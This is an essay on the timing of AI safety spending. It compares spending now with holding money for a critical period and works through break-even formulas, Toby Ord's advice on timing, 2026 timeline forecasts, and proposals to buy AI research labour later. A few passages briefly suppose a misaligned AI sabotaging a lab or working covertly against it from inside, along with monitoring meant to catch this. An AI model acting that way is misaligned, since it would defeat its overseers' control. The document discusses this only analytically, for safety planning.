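# When to spend on AI safety: acting now or holding resources for a critical period

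## The choice between spending now and holding back

AI safety is the effort to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence, whether people lose control of a system or a few people use one to seize power. Everyone who works on the problem has limited money, skills and influence, and must decide how much to use this year and how much to keep. The decision is hard mainly because they don't know when the danger will come. Serious estimates for the arrival of very capable AI run from 2027 to the middle of the century.

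A foundation chooses between spending now and holding back each time it sets a grant budget. A donor whose wealth is in shares makes the same choice by selling them or keeping them. A campaign group with a few friendly legislators can ask them for a difficult vote this session or wait for a better bill. An AI lab can give computing power to safety research today or reserve it for the months when its own models begin to speed up research. A 23-year-old researcher faces the choice with her career. Five years on a doctorate would make her better at the work, but the important decisions might be over by the time she finishes.

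### Crunch time and four risk profiles

A charity that buys malaria nets loses little by spreading its budget evenly over the years. The case for spending unevenly on AI safety rests on "crunch time", a short period around the arrival of very capable AI that some people think will contain most of the risk and most of the chance to reduce it. *Slowing AI*, a series on how to gain time before dangerous AI arrives, describes how this period would differ. Stronger models would help with safety research, researchers would know what the dangerous system looks like instead of guessing, and governments would be attentive. Labs could also put in the extra resources needed to make the system safe, known as the "alignment tax", because the system would exist. However, the field would be more crowded, and events might move too fast for anyone to keep up. *Slowing AI* concludes that, roughly speaking,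 time is more valuable during crunch time, but how much more is unclear even for a particular goal.

Many of these advantages also depend on people noticing that crunch time has begun. If a lab keeps its results secret for four months, an outside foundation can't act on them during that time.

How much the timing of spending matters depends on the risk profile, meaning how the danger is distributed over the years. In an early peak, most of the danger falls in the next two or three years, as labs hand AI research over to AI systems that improve faster than anyone can check them. A late peak has the same shape but comes in the 2030s or 2040s, perhaps because current methods stall first. In a long spread, each year for decades brings a moderate chance of disaster, and no single year is decisive. In the fourth profile, the technical problem is solved and AI systems do what their owners ask, but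 a government, a company or a small group inside one uses them to make its own power permanent, perhaps years after alignment research has ended.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* distinguishes state risk, which comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition and so accumulates every year, from transition risk, which comes from leaving that condition. Risk concentrated in a short peak is mostly transition risk, while risk spread over many years is mostly state risk. A total risk of 20 percent, for example, could all fall in one year, or it could come from a hazard (the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet) of about 1.1 percent a year for twenty years. Someone who waits three years before acting might be too late to reduce any of the risk in the first case, but in the second only about a sixth of it would have passed.

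### How money, skills and influence keep

Money holds its value better than other resources, at least in theory. A broad share fund might return 7 percent a year over the long run. But it can lose a third of its value in a bad year, and its owner can die, get sued or take up another cause. Money is also useful only once competent people receive it, so even a fund that has tripled is not much use to a field with too few of them.

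Skills and organisations can't be saved for later the way money can. A good evaluation team takes years to form, improves by working and drifts apart if it has nothing to do. No amount of money can create an established institution in a month. This is a reason to spend early even for people who think crunch time is what matters. If researchers' hours are scarce enough then, saving a few days of their time can justify months of preparation now.

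Political capital, the trust and access that let a group get a policy adopted, is the hardest to predict. Some of it expires, as when a sympathetic legislator loses a seat, and some is used up. But it can also grow with use, since a law that passes creates an agency, a staff and a precedent. *Slowing AI* argues that policies to slow dangerous AI now would mostly make similar policies more likely later. It makes an exception for a leading lab's head start. A lab six months ahead of its rivals can spend those six months on caution only once. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 computing operations would also use up the leaders' head start, because everyone else could catch up while they waited.

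Openings can also arrive without warning. *AI #185*, a September 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter, describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI lab Anthropic with a public warning, and people who had kept quiet began to say openly that AI might kill everyone. It also notes that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had just introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A group that had saved up influence would want to use it that week.

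Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to start with transparency laws and write binding rules once those laws have produced evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, and governments move slowly. On that schedule, the binding rules could easily come too late.

### A break-even rule for one unit

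Suppose a donor has one spare unit of money, small enough that using it changes nothing else. Spent now, it does an amount of good v₀, counting all the after-effects, such as people it trains who are still at work in the critical period. Or the donor can hold it for T years. At a yearly return r it grows by a factor G = (1 + r)^T. With probability p the critical period has not yet passed when the T years are up. If it hasn't, there is a further probability q that the donor can find good uses and get the money to them in time. Each unit then does an amount of good v₁. The expected good from holding is v₁ × G × p × q, and holding wins if that exceeds v₀. Dividing both sides by v₀ gives

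(v₁ / v₀) × G × p × q > 1

Over three years at 7 percent, G is 1.07³, or 1.225. If there is a 40 percent chance that the critical period ends before the three years are up, p is 0.6 and Gp falls to 0.735. Waiting is then better only if later work is worth more than 1 / 0.735, or 1.36, times as much as present work. If the donor also has only a 50 percent chance of using the money in time, this threshold doubles to 2.7.

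The table gives this break-even multiple for other chances, again for three years at 7 percent.

| Chance that the critical period comes first | Money always usable in time | Usable half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| 70% | 2.72 | 5.44 |

The right-hand column never drops below 1.6. So for someone who doubts they could spend quickly when the critical period came, holding back makes sense only if later work would be a good deal better than present work. This is true even if they are sure the period is more than three years off, because the interest they would earn does not make up for a slow grants process.

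The rule assumes that money left over after the critical period is worthless, which is about right for an early peak that ends in catastrophe but wrong for the profile with late entrenched power. The growth factor should be the growth in futures where the period has not yet passed. A donor's AI shares may rise sharply in just those futures where there is no time left to use them. The value of one more unit, v₁, falls as more money arrives at once, so a large funder needs a spending schedule for the whole fund, which this rule can't supply.

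The ratio v₁ / v₀ is the least certain of these numbers. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the research group Forethought, addresses the related question of whether a given effort does more good if AI comes soon or if it comes late. The usual argument favours effort aimed at the early case, because fewer people are prepared for it and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought replies that a longer wait lets resources and understanding grow before the critical period, so each unit of effort may achieve more in the late case. If Forethought is right, a donor who thinks the early case is more dangerous also needs to judge whether the money would change anything in it.

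### Patient philanthropy

In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey worked out how a saver should divide consumption over time. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies a version of his result to charitable funds. If a funder's returns diminish logarithmically, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the funder should spend a share of the fund each year equal to its discount rate, the yearly rate at which it reduces the weight it gives to later results.

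*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) examines how funders of the same cause behave when they have different discount rates. In a variety of circumstances, the patient funders invest all their money for a long time before spending any. The intuition is that impatient funders will pay for the early years anyway, so a patient funder does more by letting money grow until the impatient funders' money runs low. This idea is central to patient philanthropy, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours discussed at length in the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. The interview also covered which causes need money now and whether some donors should be patient while others are not.

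Under the break-even rule, AI safety may be a cause that needs money now. If work is equally valuable in every year and always usable, the rule is to wait while the yearly return on investment exceeds the yearly chance that the critical period arrives and passes. If that chance is a quarter of one percent, almost any investment beats spending, and a fund can wait for decades. But a 40 percent chance over three years is about 16 percent a year, which is more than ordinary investments return.

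Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, raises another objection to holding back, which is that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, distributed $10 billion today and the recipients put it in an index fund returning 7 percent a year, it would grow to about $8.7 trillion in a century, just as it would if the donor invested it. I think this objection succeeds against compounding as a reason to hold back, unless the donor is a better investor than the recipients. It doesn't address the other reason, that a donor in 2029 may know far better which safety work is worth funding.

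### Forecasts in late 2026

Of the inputs to this choice, people disagree most about the chance that the critical period comes first. A number of them revised their estimates in November 2026 after a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, then estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance.

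All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By then, roughly, a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Suppose the critical period ends when that happens, and a funder holds money for just one year at a 7 percent return. For waiting to break even, a dollar of later work would have to be worth 1.4 times a dollar of present work at the low end of their range, and 2.7 times at the high end.

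Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same week. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, told the audience that superintelligence is closer than expected (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). In an interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current course, and the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Within days the warnings had reached the defence press, where *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

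Many informed people still expect longer timelines. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. The median in the largest survey of AI researchers was 2047, though the answers date from 2023. Estimates of the danger differ even more than estimates of the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Amodei has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25 percent.

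Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. The report concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether an AI that is superhuman at that job would quickly become superhuman at all others. People with long timelines have always said that this later step is the slow one, because data from other fields is lacking. If the step takes years, the critical period is closer to a long spread than an early peak, and a donor's reserve would still be useful after 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position in between, shifting strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards a runaway acceleration afterwards.

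Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the extrapolations themselves. They imply that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show and 41 times as long as Google's. I think this is a good reason to distrust the task-length charts, but a weaker one to expect slow progress overall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, especially superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions). Company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

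The forecast dates also change often. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, pushed his estimate back from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November he joined the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These are different milestones, but a donor who budgeted according to his forecasts would have revised the budget three times in about a year.

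In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of that 2027 milestone at somewhat under 50 percent and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the milestone isn't reached by then. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners name their triggers in advance, such as the day AI systems can finish multi-week software projects alone or do more than half of AI research. For someone holding a reserve, such a trigger is the signal to start spending, and it is useful only if enough months remain afterward to hire people and pay for their work.

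## Toby Ord's advice on when to use people, in 2014 and 2026

People can't save this year's working hours for 2030, so for them the timing question is mostly which kind of work to do first. Toby Ord answered it in July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, for everyone trying to prevent human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Ord is a philosopher at Oxford and a co-founder of Giving What We Can, whose members give away part of their income. He returned to the question in 2026, when the danger looked much closer and the field was far larger.

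### The five effects

Only one of Ord's five effects favours waiting. He calls it nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. His example is a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that the main danger was something other than AI or a different part of AI, that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. She made no mistake, but if she had started later, she would have wasted less effort because she would have known more.

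Course setting is more valuable when done early. Suppose effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, are training many specialists against one risk when they ought to be training generalists. Noticing this in the first year would prevent nearly all the misdirected training, but by the tenth year it would prevent little.

Self-improvement is also worth more when done early. A degree is more valuable at 22 than at 50 because there are more years left to use it. Ord also counts better time management, political influence and, for an organisation, a lower risk of collapse as self-improvement. The gain has to last and need little upkeep.

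Growth means using an hour of work now to get more hours of work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can add much more labour than that, because recruits bring in other recruits. Ord thought a movement could grow by more than 10 percent a year until it had reached the people who were easiest to persuade, so an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that a movement that grows too quickly can lose its values or fall apart.

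The last effect, serial depth, comes from work that has to happen in order, just as the ninth floor of a skyscraper has to be built before the tenth. If safety research needs many such stages, hiring a thousand researchers in the final year won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord roughly estimated that specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour used early for growth or for a better direction could produce ten times as much value. The first estimate is a very strong claim. Under the break-even rule, it makes later work worth ten times present work, so even with no growth, waiting is better unless the chance that the critical period comes first is above 90 percent.

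Ord therefore wanted people to focus mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth in the decade after 2014, and to do most direct research in the decades after that. Career advice would change from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. He assumed that people would do the later research, but a funder in 2026 can also hope to buy it from AI systems.

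Ord still saw a case for some early research on specific risks. A movement may need it to find out whether a risk is real, or which part of it matters. It can give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. It also helps with raising money and keeping supporters, who would drift away if the work stayed abstract for years. In each case, the main reason to do the research is its effect on the movement's direction or growth, rather than its technical results.

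### What happened to the advice

Ord's schedule depended on having a lot of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave 2040 as the year by which there was an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the most-cited researchers gave 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the full results. Of the 549 people approached, 170 replied, and the 2050 figure came from only 29 of them. Respondents also gave the year by which they saw a one in ten chance, which Ord's essay leaves out. The median answer was 2022, eight years after the essay. By the experts' estimate, a movement that left most direct research until the mid-2020s was accepting about a 10 percent risk of starting too late.

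The field grew roughly as he had hoped. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Its model gives about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and the author agreed that the model's figure was too high. Growth from 30 technical researchers in 2015 to roughly 600 in 2025 is 35 percent a year. All these numbers are rough, since the author estimated each group's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

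It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from movement building. Non-technical work on AI safety, such as policy and advocacy, began to grow faster around 2023, just after ChatGPT made AI a public subject, and some of those people would have come anyway. The field also did not follow Ord's advice to hold back its research. In 2022, three quarters of the people counted were doing technical work.

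AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, is better evidence for Ord's view. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Google Scholar listed 45 researchers under the AI governance label in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Governments now compete to hire these researchers, and an office that needed one in 2025 could not have trained someone that year.

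Ord was also right that organisations need protecting from collapse. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran the survey he relied on, closed in 2024. Five of the roughly 70 technical groups and researchers in the growth analysis were active by 2014, and two of those have since stopped.

The other one to stop was the technical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known early group. It worked on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates the closure to 2024 and lists the institute under advocacy from then on. A group may also stop because it thinks time is short, so the closure doesn't show that the mathematics was useless. But most of the rest of the field has moved to other problems. By 2025 about 8 people on the list still worked on agent foundations,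 against about 80 on the safety of large language models, a technology that did not exist in 2014.

Few people could have planned for language models. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing multiple answers. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, while 39.6 percent chose neural networks and almost a third chose "completely unknown" methods.

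The picture of the danger also changed, so the researcher in Ord's 2014 example, with her ten years on self-improving AI, would have prepared for a rather different kind of system. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord contrasts the old idea of self-improvement with the present one. In the old version, a single program rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene, so its makers have to specify human values perfectly before they start it. In the present version, thousands of researchers and AI systems improve models together in steps, and people can still correct errors along the way. Current models also reason in human language, so researchers can read much of their reasoning, which Ord calls an extraordinary and unexpected advantage.

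Some early technical work remained useful, however. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips. Within five years labs were using the same method to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. People still argue over whether this reduced the danger, because it also made chatbots good enough to sell. It is nevertheless a clear case of specific research that stayed useful, and for longer than the couple of years of lead time in Ord's business examples. The work that lasted was done on neural networks, the kind of system that labs went on to build. That fits his account of nearsightedness, but it also means that by 2017 some researchers could already foresee enough to do useful direct work, seven years before his schedule called for much of it.

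### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord stopped planning around a middle date. He now puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He treats its arrival as the deadline for anyone's work on AI risk.

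Ord argues for such a wide range because informed people have disagreed for years, and none of them has good grounds for assuming that the others are wrong. Forecasters known for early dates also have wide ranges. At the time of the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His 80 percent interval ended after 2050.

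Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because some experts think it won't. But he suspects that people in the AI safety community have gone too far the other way, from insuring against an early date to betting on it, though he admits it is hard to know everything the community is doing.

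So he lists slow work that he thinks it underrates:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement
- writing a book
- foundational research
- completing a PhD or making a major career change
- climbing the ladder in government or another large organisation
- training promising students

Most of these achieve less than quicker options over three years but can achieve far more over a longer period. Giving What We Can began in 2009 and now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the effect he would have had by giving alone.

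Nearsightedness is also a problem in political planning. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the president will be someone nobody can name today. By then, a crash may have removed the companies that now lead, and China may have built its own chip industry. A plan built around the people currently in charge could become as outdated as one built around self-rewriting code. Ord concludes that people should be slower to compromise their principles to please whichever government or company is most powerful at the time.

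### The book that needs five years

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI might come first. It came out in 2020, and people who work on these risks still tell him that it brought them into the field. For some years afterwards he believed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

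A book takes about five years to have a substantial effect, counting the planning, the book deal, the writing, the publisher's delay and a year or more for readers to act on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless when transformative AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, it retains 80 percent of its expected value. To match a project that has its effect immediately, it would have to be 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as good.

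Someone who puts most of the probability before 2029, as the AI Futures Project's latest forecast nearly does, might see a 60 percent chance within five years. The book then keeps 40 percent of its value, so it has to be 2.5 times as good as the alternative to match it. That penalty is much larger, but a book three times as good would still be the better choice, and Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

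With a forecast this early, the spread of probability across the years matters as well as the total. Suppose the forecaster puts 55 percent on the two years before 2029 and only 5 percent on the three years after. A two-year project keeps 45 percent of its value and the five-year book keeps 40 percent, so the book needs to be only an eighth better to match the project. This forecaster has a strong reason to prefer work that pays off within months, but once a project needs two years, extending it to five loses little more of its value.

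The simple sum also treats every world as equally worth preparing for. A commenter disputes this in the top reply to the forum version of *Broad Timelines*. The commenter puts a 50 percent chance on full automation of AI research within five years and thinks most people should prepare for early arrival. Besides the usual argument that early arrival is more dangerous and more neglected, the commenter argues that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. They add that work aimed at an early date tends to remain useful if the date is late, while slow work is less useful if the date is early.

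A small extension of Ord's sum can include this. Let P be the chance that AI arrives within five years. A quick project does one unit of good if AI arrives later than that, and L units if it arrives sooner. The book does m units of good in the late case and none in the early one. The two are equal when

m = 1 + L × P / (1 − P)

The table shows how many times as good the book has to be in the late case.

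| Chance of arrival within five years | Early worlds count half (L = 0.5) | Equal (L = 1) | Early worlds count triple (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 60% | 1.75 | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 5.00 | 13.00 |

At a 60 percent chance, the requirement ranges from 1.75 to 5.5 depending only on L. Two people with the same timelines can therefore disagree about the book because one expects more leverage in early worlds and the other, like Forethought, suspects that effort may achieve more in late ones.

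The case for slow work depends most on m, for which there is little evidence. In the interview with Wiblin in July, when his median was still 2038, Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its value and still be worth doing if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. But his examples, Giving What We Can, AI governance and *The Precipice*, are successes he picked out afterwards, and most new organisations and books achieve far less. An author deciding today whether to write a book needs to know the average impact of similar books, including those that nobody read.

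Some of the slow projects also need far more than five years. A book keeps gaining readers, and a movement does most of its good once it is large. By Ord's median estimate, a project that needs 12 years keeps only half its value. But he also assumes that work that comes to fruition after transformative AI is worth nothing. Under the profile with late entrenched power, a book or a trained civil servant could still matter a good deal.

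### Neglected work and individual careers

The 2026 essay includes an effect that Ord didn't list in 2014. AI safety and governance probably have fewer people now than they will have later, so each person who does direct work now adds more. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

Technical staff have been increasing by about 21 percent a year, a rate that makes the field about 2.6 times as large after five years. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so one who joins today is worth roughly 2.6 who join in five years. On Ord's forecast, the risk of being late multiplies this by only 1.25. Someone who spends five years preparing for direct work would therefore have to become about 3.2 times as productive to make up for both effects. If the chance of arrival within those five years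 is 60 percent, they would have to become about 6.5 times as productive.

The same reasoning weakens his 2014 advice. Between 2015 and 2025 the number of technical researchers rose about twentyfold. If an hour of research in 2015 had a tenth of the value because it was so likely to miss its target, the small size of the field would still have made an extra researcher then worth about two in 2025. This probably overstates the early researcher's value, since assuming logarithmic returns makes extra people in very small fields look especially valuable, and Ord's tenfold discount already includes some allowance for work that others would have done anyway. But he ended the 2014 essay by wondering whether he had missed a major effect, and this one is large enough to cancel most of his case for delaying direct research.

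A 23-year-old deciding on a five-year doctorate is in a somewhat better position than someone deciding whether to write a book, because a doctoral student can publish useful research in the second year. Her choice depends mainly on what she could do instead. If a safety team would hire her now and teach her on the job, she would gain skill while doing neglected work, and the doctorate would have to be very good to be the better option. If nobody would hire her without a doctorate, she gives up much less by doing one.

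Ord told Wiblin that the community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government over ten years should take it. He also warns against choosing a career to avoid regret. Someone whose PhD becomes pointless in its fourth year will feel foolish, but her decision may still have been right given what she knew when she started.

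Following this advice requires knowing roughly what everyone else is doing, and people disagree about that. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* doubts that the field has hedged at all against AI arriving early. The commenter argues that many researchers study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if AI came soon, and that too few people work on gaining more time. Staff counts by topic can't settle the disagreement, because one person in a research area may be planning for 2028 and another for 2040.

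## The plan to buy AI labour at the critical moment

A donor who hopes to buy safety research from AI systems can keep the money invested until the systems are good enough, then pay for a great deal of research in a short time. Unlike money, skilled people and working teams can't be saved for later, but this plan wouldn't require that, because anyone with money could rent AI systems by the hour to do the research.

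### Why late work might be worth ten times as much

In a 2023 argument about whether faster AI progress could ever help safety, Paul Christiano wrote that losing a year now and getting back half a year later would break even if later years were twice as good as present ones. He also guessed that most of the safety community's work had a tenth or less of the value of work done closer to catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller. This is presumably because a few early projects are far better than the rest. A donor who can recognise those projects should compare late work with them, and so use a multiplier below ten.

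Christiano was also talking about time rather than money. He valued later years partly because he expected other people to invest much more in safety as the danger gets closer. That investment makes an extra month more valuable, since more people can use it, but reduces the value of an extra dollar, since much more money is already being spent.

Other reasons for the gap do apply to money. Safety experiments today have to use stand-ins for the dangerous models they are meant to study. A team testing whether its monitoring would catch a model capable of sabotaging a lab has to use models that can't do that, and the results may not carry over. This is the most acute form of the problem Ord calls nearsightedness. On an extreme version of the view, 90 percent of the real work will happen between the day a lab finishes training the first model that could cause a catastrophe and the day it starts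 using that model internally. Each day of delay at that stage might cost the lab a billion dollars in revenue, so the period would be short and any help during it would be very valuable.

Policy work depends on timing for a different reason. A technical result can make a system safer even if few people have heard of it, but a policy proposal has no effect until someone in power adopts it. *Slowing AI* predicts that as dangerous AI approaches, labs and governments will see the situation more accurately and act more in line with their beliefs.

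The plan to hold a reserve depends mainly on the third reason, that AI can do the research itself. If one researcher with a budget can direct a thousand capable AI systems, money that would have paid for one more salary in 2026 might later pay for a whole research programme.

### How the safety tax rises and falls

The alignment tax, or safety tax, changes with a system's capability. It is probably low for early systems about as clever as people. Such a system would find it hard to build its own power base or secretly run a leading lab, and a lab looking for an AI working against it from the inside would have a good chance of finding it. The tax has probably fallen again by the time systems are strongly superintelligent, because people and earlier AIs will have worked out much of how to supervise something smarter than themselves. It would then peak in between, when AI is mildly or moderately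 superhuman, because such a system is dangerous if misaligned and the methods for controlling it are new.

The peak is also when different kinds of research are most likely to move at different speeds. Until then, every field moves at the speed of human researchers, so none can get too far ahead. Once AI does the work, a field it can automate early may advance much faster than one it can't. Capabilities research has an advantage because a lab can measure a model's performance on a test more easily than its safety.

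Suppose a lab puts 10 percent of its research effort into safety, and AI then makes its capabilities research ten times as fast but its safety research only twice as fast. To keep the same balance of progress between the two, the lab would have to raise the safety share to about 36 percent. If AI sped up both equally, 10 percent would still be enough.

This picture is a considered guess, made without data from the period it describes. If it is right, most of the need for safety effort comes late, which favours holding resources in reserve. But safety work on early AI systems can't wait, because those systems arrive first and already pose some risk. Political groundwork also has to start early, since labs and governments with no history of agreement won't easily accept a high safety tax at short notice. Safety research also has to be made easier to automate before the need peaks, or there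 will be little useful AI labour for donors to buy.

### What a reserve would buy

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (summer 2026), Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill make a financial case for philanthropists to spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. That October, MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed how to use charitable money during and after such a period in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*. Their conversation covers spending on AI labour and the problems that remain even if AI never takes over.

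They argue that markets don't seem to have priced in transformative AI, so a donor who takes it seriously should expect a suitable investment to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. The money would also be easier to use. Charities grow slowly today largely because hiring is hard, and an AI that could fully replace a human worker would remove that limit.

The money would mainly buy research that the market neglects. Forethought's examples include defence against biological attack, information security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), as well as "armchair" subjects such as population ethics and social choice theory, which asks how a group should combine its members' preferences into one decision. MacAskill and Davidson also worry that only a small elite might get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and discuss what it would take to avoid that.

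Forethought argues that private money would still matter even with so much cheap intelligence, because prices would change faster than large institutions could react. Work that nobody could have afforded a year earlier would become cheap, and for a while a nimble donor could find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". Forethought also rejects treating the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline. Ord gives no value to work that comes to fruition after transformative AI, while a donor who follows Forethought expects to do some of the most useful spending then.

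The plan is meant for large donors, and the case for waiting is much weaker for small ones. Even a large donor might not be the right person to carry it out, because someone who saves for years can lose interest or change values. MacAskill and Davidson therefore consider giving control irrevocably to independent foundations bound by a written constitution. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider letting others direct much of their giving.

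### The break-even rule with a tenfold multiplier

The case for a reserve looks very strong if late work really is worth ten times as much as present work. With the earlier figures of three years of returns at 7 percent and a 40 percent chance of being too late, holding money does 10 × 1.225 × 0.6 = 7.35 times as much expected good as spending it now, before allowing for the chance of failing to use it in time. Waiting is better if the chance of using the money in time is above 1 / 7.35, or about 14 percent.

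The table shows how likely a donor must be to use the money in time, for smaller multipliers and other chances of being too late.

| How many times as valuable late work is | 10% chance of being too late | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 18% | 27% | 54% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 91% |
| 2 | 45% | 68% | waiting always loses |

If the investment also grew tenfold, the 14 percent would fall to under 2 percent. Few donors should rely on that growth, because the gains on AI shares may be badly timed. But the shares do offer some insurance against higher prices. If a rush of demand made AI labour expensive, the companies selling it would probably be worth more, so a donor who owned their shares could better afford it.

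With a multiplier of ten, the plan still works despite ordinary delays in grantmaking. It fails if the multiplier is only two or three, or if the money can buy almost nothing at the critical moment.

### What could go wrong with the purchase

Other donors may be holding the same shares and waiting for the same moment. This is the first objection in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, which Carol N wrote for the grantmaking platform Manifund in August 2026. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits and the money grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other people plan to give, also held in AI shares, will have grown to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share falls to about 1 percent. If a gift's effect is proportional to its share of the year's funding, as this model assumes, the later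 year would have to matter 50 times as much as this one to justify waiting.

The result depends heavily on how much of that $100 billion would go to the same cause. If only a tenth of it did, the donor's later share would be 9 percent, and the later year would have to be worth only five or six times as much as the present one, so a tenfold multiplier would justify waiting.

Donors would keep giving under MacAskill's proposal. He estimates in a draft that a large donor might give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund thinks the share should be 30 to 50 percent. Manifund also doubts that anyone can move quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones and do it well. Organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and funders learn by looking back at earlier grants.

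MacAskill has a similar worry about his own argument. Scaling up philanthropy may require learning from the real world one step at a time, which more thinking can't speed up. Some protective work clearly has this problem, since testing how crops grow under a simulated nuclear winter takes growing seasons and a pilot factory takes time to build. If wars and pandemics become more likely around the time very capable AI arrives, that work has to be finished beforehand.

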